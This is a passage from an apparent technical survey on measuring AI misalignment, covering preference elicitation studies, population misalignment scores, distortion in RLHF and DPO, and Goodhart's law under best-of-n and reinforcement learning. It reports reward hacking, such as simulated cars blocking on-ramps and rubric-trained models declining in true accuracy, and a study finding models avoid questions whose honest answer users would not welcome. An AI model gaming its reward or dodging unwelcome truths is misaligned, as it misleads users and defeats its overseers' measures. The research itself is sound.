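The human side of the comparison is weaker because the researchers used a language model to simulate the preferences of politicians and a citizen assembly. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, models trained as assistants exaggerated the differences between groups of people about twofold. Preferences that are close to the simulated assembly's may therefore not be close to those of real citizens.

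Forcing a choice can also make an indifferent model appear to have a preference. This happens if the model usually picks "A" in one wording and the repeated questions don't cancel that out. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of offers and their features instead of forced choices. No model's answers were consistent with a single utility function in dollars, and sometimes different kinds of question reversed which offer was better. A utility function fitted to one kind of question may therefore fail to predict answers to another.

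### From answers to actions

A model's stated preferences affect the world only if they influence what it does. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that they do. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This evidence is limited because the models were still only answering questions.

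A model's choices in realistic scenarios can differ considerably from its stated values. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked two models' values first by asking about them directly, then by the actions the models chose in risky dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked, but it came first in their choices.

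Part of this gap may come from which answers the questions allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that letting models answer neutrally when asked about their values made their stated values agree much better with their forced choices in scenarios. When the scenarios also allowed neutral answers, many models chose them so consistently that the correlation fell to about zero or below. Some of the preferences in these studies may therefore have been weak or missing.

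Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's fitted utilities affect the quality of its work. The utilities they fitted to seven models predicted 94.4% of new choices between outcomes. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Work for a highly preferred outcome beat work for a dispreferred one in 51.2% of judged comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Urging the model to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

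This is good evidence that the utilities do not act as incentives for effort. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had to choose between the outcomes itself, and the models may not have treated the promised funding as real.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real choices by having 20 models pick a task and then start on it. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not welcome. According to the fitted scores, a model choosing between such a question and an otherwise similar one would pick the first only about one time in seven. This could do a lot of harm to a user who needs bad news, but the scores measure only how often a model avoids a question, not how much that harms the user.

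### When people disagree with each other

So far, each measure has compared a model with one person or with a summary of many. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, instead measure misalignment across a whole population of people and AI systems. Each agent $i$ has a goal in each problem area, such as food shopping, and a weight $w_i$ from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about that area. Researchers give each pair of goals a conflict value $c_{ij}$, from 0 for compatible to 1 for mutually exclusive. With $n$ agents, the misalignment in one area is

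$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij}\sqrt{w_i\,w_j},$$

and the overall score is the average over areas.

In one case study, the agents are a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. For groceries, the conflict between each pair's goals is only 0.1, and the misalignment score is 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, while the recommender's goal is the largest possible bill. Their conflict is 0.9, which their weights of 0.6 and 1.0 reduce to 0.70. The shop's conflicts with the customer and the recommender contribute 0.32 and 0.25, and averaging the three pairs gives a score of 0.42. Overall misalignment is 0.26. A single figure for the recommender would not show that it serves the customer well for groceries and badly for household goods.

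The averages can mislead when one area matters far more than the rest. Another case study from Kierans and colleagues covers a self-driving car and a pedestrian, with eight areas that range from hitting the pedestrian to driving at the wrong speed. If the two conflict completely in all eight areas, the formula gives 0.21, less than for the shopping example. If they conflict only over the collision, it gives 0.09, the same as for groceries.

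The score also falls to zero if either party doesn't care about an area. An AI system with no concern for a person's safety has a weight of 0 there, so the formula treats the two as perfectly aligned, even though this indifference could be very dangerous. And because every pair counts equally, a lone AI system in complete conflict with 999 people who agree with each other produces a misalignment score of only 0.002. The researchers recommend against giving some agents more weight in the sampling, for fairness. Equal weighting is reasonable for counting people's opinions, but it leaves out how much power each agent has.

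### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose when users disagree. They borrow the idea of distortion from voting theory. For alignment, they define it as the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}},$$

so 1 is perfect. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user compares responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with her utilities multiplied by $\beta$ as the scores. A larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. At $\beta=5$, a user chooses a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99% of the time.

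Even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the best response. Suppose 20% of users have a food allergy. They value a recipe with an allergy warning at 1 and every other recipe at 0. The remaining 80% value the warning recipe at 0 and the others at 0.1. With $\beta=5$, allergic users choose the warning recipe 99% of the time and the others choose it 38% of the time, so it wins about half of all comparisons. The other recipes also win about half, so the warning recipe looks no better than they do. Yet its average utility is 0.2, 2.5 times their average of 0.08. Comparisons miss this difference because the allergic users' preference is ten times as strong but moves their choices only about four times as far from 50%.

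For large numbers of possible responses and one comparison per user, Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\delta=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 2.53 at $\beta=5$ and close to $\beta/2$ for larger values. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. Instead of fitting a reward model, it looks for a policy that would win at least half of its comparisons against any other allowed policy. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse:

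| Method | Free to change the model completely | Must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, at most $\delta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without any limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

A simplified version of their proof shows how RLHF can fail. In it, 97% of users value response c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while 3% value b at 1 and the others at 0. Almost every comparison in the data involves c. c usually wins, but it loses to b 3.6% of the time and to a only 3.2%, so RLHF gives b a higher reward than a. If the starting model almost never gives c and has to stay close to its original behaviour, training can only shift it between a and b. RLHF shifts it to b, which has an average utility of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for a. Nash learning avoids this mistake because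 it compares only policies that the model could adopt.

These are worst cases, and the RLHF example depends on a large mismatch between the comparisons in the data and the model's responses. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Their result for when there is no limit on how much the model can change also applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit a single score per model to votes from people with different needs, so the top-ranked model may be much less useful on average than one below it.

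Unlike most benchmarks in this section, distortion accounts for how strongly people feel. But it is a ratio, so it depends on a zero point that utility theory leaves arbitrary. Adding 1 to every utility in the recipe example changes nobody's preferences but lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1. Distortion also considers only average utility. If 5% of users had the allergy instead of 20%, the recipes without a warning would have the higher average utility, 0.095 against 0.05. A model would then have a perfect distortion of 1 if it never gave the warning, even to allergic users.

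## Why a small distance can still allow large harm under optimisation

Nearly all the measures described so far average over a sample of pairs, menus, transitions or survey questions. The average can be small even if two preference orderings differ badly in a few places. Those differences matter under optimisation because an agent that searches for outcomes it rates highly tends to find the ones it overrates.

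### One harmful reply in 1,000

Suppose an assistant gives E once in 1,000 replies and otherwise gives A, B, C and D equally often. A developer scores its replies with a reward model that ranks them as Agent 2 does, with E first and the others in the correct order. The model misorders two random replies only if exactly one of them is E, which happens 0.2% of the time. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 99.8%, and a test on 1,000 random pairs has a 14% chance of containing no errors.

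Best-of-n returns E whenever at least one of the n replies is E, which has probability $1-0.999^n$:

| n | Chance of returning E | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8.39 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 9.18 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 8.24 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −0.47 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −59.6 |

At first, the benefit of the reward model ranking A to D well outweighs the added risk of E. From n = 15 onwards, the user would be better off with no selection. This rise and fall illustrates Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

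Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact formula for such curves. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of replies whose score is at quantile $u$, where $u=1$ is the highest score. The expected true reward from best-of-n is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ is concentrated near $u=1$. At $n=64$, nearly half of the selected replies come from the top 1% of scores, and that 1% hardly affects average accuracy. If two reward models give the same $Q$ everywhere except in the top share $\delta$, their results can differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ of the reward range. With $\delta=0.001$, this limit equals the chance of returning E in the table.

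### Low average error, high regret

The problem remains if we measure the size of errors instead of counting them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a reward model has an average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ over the starting policy's replies. An error of size $e$ on a reply with probability $p$ adds only $pe^2$ to that average, so a rare reply can have a very large error.

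They prove that for any method of choosing replies, there is a true reward function and a reward model with this average error for which regret is at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

$C$ measures how rarely the starting policy gives the replies of the better policy used for comparison. If the better policy always gives the same reply, and the starting policy gives that reply with probability $p$, then $C=1/p$. With $p=1/1{,}000$, $\varepsilon^2=0.001$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret can be at least 0.25. No method can avoid this, because different true reward functions can fit the same scores equally well.

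Regularisation, which penalises moving away from the starting policy, can prevent the extra harm caused by searching too hard. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a threshold. Their alternative, which uses a chi-squared penalty, does not get worse with more samples and achieves the lowest regret possible given the reward model's error. On school maths problems, increasing n eventually reduced accuracy for best-of-n but not for the alternative. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives a regret bound for best-of-n that grows with the reward model's largest error on any reply, not its average error. It also finds that a softer version, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, can help when the reward model is weak.

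In tasks with many steps, an error in the proxy at one state can be enough to cause large harm, as Mirage showed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that passes through an intermediate state on its way to a goal worth $M$. After reaching the goal, it spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct everywhere except at the intermediate state, where it gives a reward of $M/20$ per step instead of the true reward. Under the proxy, staying in the intermediate state earns more on average than repeatedly reaching the goal, so the agent stops pursuing the goal.

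### Proxies that leave something out

Reward functions also commonly omit something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several valued attributes and limited resources, where the agent's reward function covers only some of the attributes. They assume that utility and resource use both rise with every attribute. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because lowering it frees resources that the agent can use to raise an attribute it is rewarded for.

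"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommender whose utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Limited resources mean that the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose each value starts at 4, for a total of 16, and the system is rewarded only for revenue and engagement. It can use spare resources to raise both to 5.8, which brings the total to 19.7. After that, it can raise them further only by reducing diversity and well-being. When those reach 0, revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

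Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a proxy that omits some attributes of utility can cause an arbitrarily large loss if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and each attribute brings diminishing utility for the resources spent on it. The distance between such a proxy and the true utility may still be small. If utility is the sum of 100 attributes that vary independently and equally, a proxy that omits one of them is at an EPIC distance of only 0.05.

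The paper also offers two remedies. If the agent keeps the omitted attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy can be a real gain, but this is difficult when nobody has a list of what the proxy omits. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes they currently care about most. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond.

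### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe however an agent optimises them. They call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. When policies can involve chance, two functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them assigns every policy the same value.

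The condition is this strict because it covers gambles as well as single replies. A proxy that gives 1 for any good reply and 0 for E never reverses the user's preference between two replies. But it favours D over a gamble with a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of E. The user prefers the gamble, which is worth 8.9 to her, while D is worth 7.

The simplest version of the proof uses the same idea. Two unhackable reward functions must share a best policy and a worst policy, unless one is indifferent among all policies. If they disagree about how far some policy lies between those two, we can mix the best and worst policies so that the mixture scores higher than that policy on one function and lower on the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy does not prevent this. Unhackable proxies do exist if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies,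 and the proxy in the example is unhackable if the agent must pick a single reply.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. In the example, the user can lose at most 3 of a possible 110 from a change that the proxy rates as no worse, so worst-case regret is only 2.7%. The definition also counts changes that lower the proxy and raise true value, which an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to make. Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable by this standard, so the label barely helps distinguish dangerous proxies from harmless ones.

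### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a graded measure, the angle between reward functions, which is a STARC metric. The paper explains Goodhart's law with the polytope of policies described earlier. Optimisation that starts inside the polytope first moves in the proxy's direction, which raises true value if the angle is below 90°. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it must follow that face, where the proxy and the true reward may favour very different directions.

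Agent 1 is only 2.6° from the user. Suppose an assistant starts by giving all five replies equally often, and its policy then shifts in whatever direction raises Agent 1's utility fastest. The chance of E falls to 0, and the user's expected utility rises from −13.2 to 8.5. Only the good replies are left, and Agent 1's preferences among them are the reverse of the user's, so further optimisation moves the policy towards D and lowers her expected utility to 7.

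The paper's stopping rule prevents this last stage. If the angle is at most $\theta$, optimisation should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy value}}{\text{size of the change in policy}}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_2\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R_2\rVert$ is the length of the canonicalised proxy. A step is guaranteed to help only if it improves every reward function within $\theta$ of the proxy, so it must be within $90°-\theta$ of the proxy's direction. For Agent 1, the threshold is 4.5. The gain per unit of change is 97 while E is being removed and 2.2 afterwards, so the rule stops at 8.5.

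The rule also works for the earlier agent that overrates one worthless reply among 1,000. It stops optimisation when the probability of that reply reaches 0.2%, whereas under full optimisation the agent would give that reply every time. A small distance can therefore limit harm if it is used to decide when to stop optimising.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated environments with randomly drawn rewards. True value rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle, which can be hard to get from samples, as the Reacher estimates described earlier show. If the true angle is larger than assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

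### Light and heavy tails

A penalty on divergence from the starting policy may not protect against Goodhart's law if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The penalty may fail when this error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

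If the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, other policies can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from it. Suppose the starting policy's chance of a proxy error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy that gives replies with errors above 1,000 once in 100 replies raises the average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that gives replies with errors above a million once in 100,000 replies raises it by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.

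The heavy-tailed policy hardly changes what most users receive, so average true utility stays about the same. "Catastrophic" here means optimisation achieves nothing, not necessarily that it causes a disaster.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, the outcome is much better, because a very high proxy reward then usually reflects high true utility as well as a large error. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, true utility rises without limit as the penalty approaches zero, provided that utility is unbounded. Gui and colleagues study best-of-n with bounded true rewards and independent errors. They show that as n grows, true reward approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, levels off if their tails are exponential, and returns to its starting average if their tails are heavier.

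Whether errors are independent of true value matters as much as how heavy their tails are. If normally distributed errors are largest for bad replies, the highest scores eventually come from those replies, and Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can become worse than choosing at random. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a heavy-tailed case in which errors are larger when true value is low, and optimisation drives true value to its minimum. They also find a harmless case, in which true value and error are jointly normal and true value varies more. True value then keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy falls to zero among the selected outcomes, so a vanishing correlation does not prove harm.

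Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of about 13. These results make their catastrophic case less likely for these models, but they don't make other forms of overoptimisation less likely, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on true utility.

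### Correlation under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as an assistant before training. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true one over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes true reward lower than under the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. In a simulation, self-driving cars optimising for average speed blocked motorway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast while other cars waited indefinitely.

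In the one-in-1,000 example, Agent 2's utilities have a correlation of 0.24 with the user's under the starting assistant, so they count as a proxy. The proxy is hackable because fully optimising it always gives E.

Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, $r$ the correlation, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under $\pi_0$. If $\pi$ does nothing that $\pi_0$ never does, then

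$$\frac{J_1(\pi)-J_1(\pi_0)}{\sigma_1}\ge\frac1r\left(\frac{J_2(\pi)-J_2(\pi_0)}{\sigma_2}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The values are averages per step, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. The bound holds because the proxy can be split into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. Changing the policy can shift the remainder's average by at most the remainder's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

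The bound supports subtracting $\sigma_2\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ from the proxy's value during training. Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare outputs than KL divergence. A policy that always gives A has a chi-squared divergence of 3 from the starting assistant and a KL divergence of 1.4. For a policy that always gives E, the values are 999 and 6.9. With the penalty, the best policy gives A about half the time and E 0.27% of the time, and the user's expected utility rises from 8.39 to about 9.05.

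The method needs a good estimate of the correlation. If the developer's sample of replies does not include E, the estimated correlation is 1, so the penalty is zero and nothing stops training from moving towards E.

The chi-squared penalty on states and actions worked well in the paper's experiments. In a simulation of insulin dosing, it raised the score from the base policy's −72.6 to −47.6, while a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 and training on the proxy without a penalty gave −599. For a language model, the two penalties performed similarly, with scores of 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, against 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. These scores use the best penalty strength for each method, which would be harder to identify without access to the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains against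 the worst reward function consistent with the correlation, and reports better worst-case results than the penalty method.

### How much optimisation happens in practice

Real systems optimise far less than many of these theorems allow, so worst-case results may exaggerate the harm. Imperfect proxies also don't always fail. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every reward makes all the scores wrong but never changes which reply best-of-n picks.

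Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using each model to choose from n responses per prompt, with n up to 32. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. Some of these failures were large. With the worst reward model, choosing from 32 programs instead of taking one at random lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. Ordinary pairwise ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting n would help. This is good evidence for pairwise accuracy when n is small, but it does not extend to searches over more than 32 responses.

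Reinforcement learning can push a policy past the point where raising its training score also raises its true score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on scores from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On a separate medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training rubric's score kept rising to 72%. On a science test, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

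*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much steeper decline in a legal-reasoning model. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy fell from 50% to 33%, while the reported KL divergence from the starting model rose only from 0.001 to 0.007. If those figures covered whole answers, accuracy could not have changed by more than about 8 points, so they are probably averages per token (a word or part of a word), which add up over a long answer. A small reported divergence therefore does not show that a policy has barely changed. Chance may also have contributed to the drop, since the test had only 84 questions, but by the end of training the model had lost 43 points on a larger test of 320.

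Even weak optimisation can do a lot of harm when many people use the same system. In the one-in-1,000 example, an assistant that answers a million requests gives about 1,000 dangerous replies without selection and about 16,000 with best-of-16.
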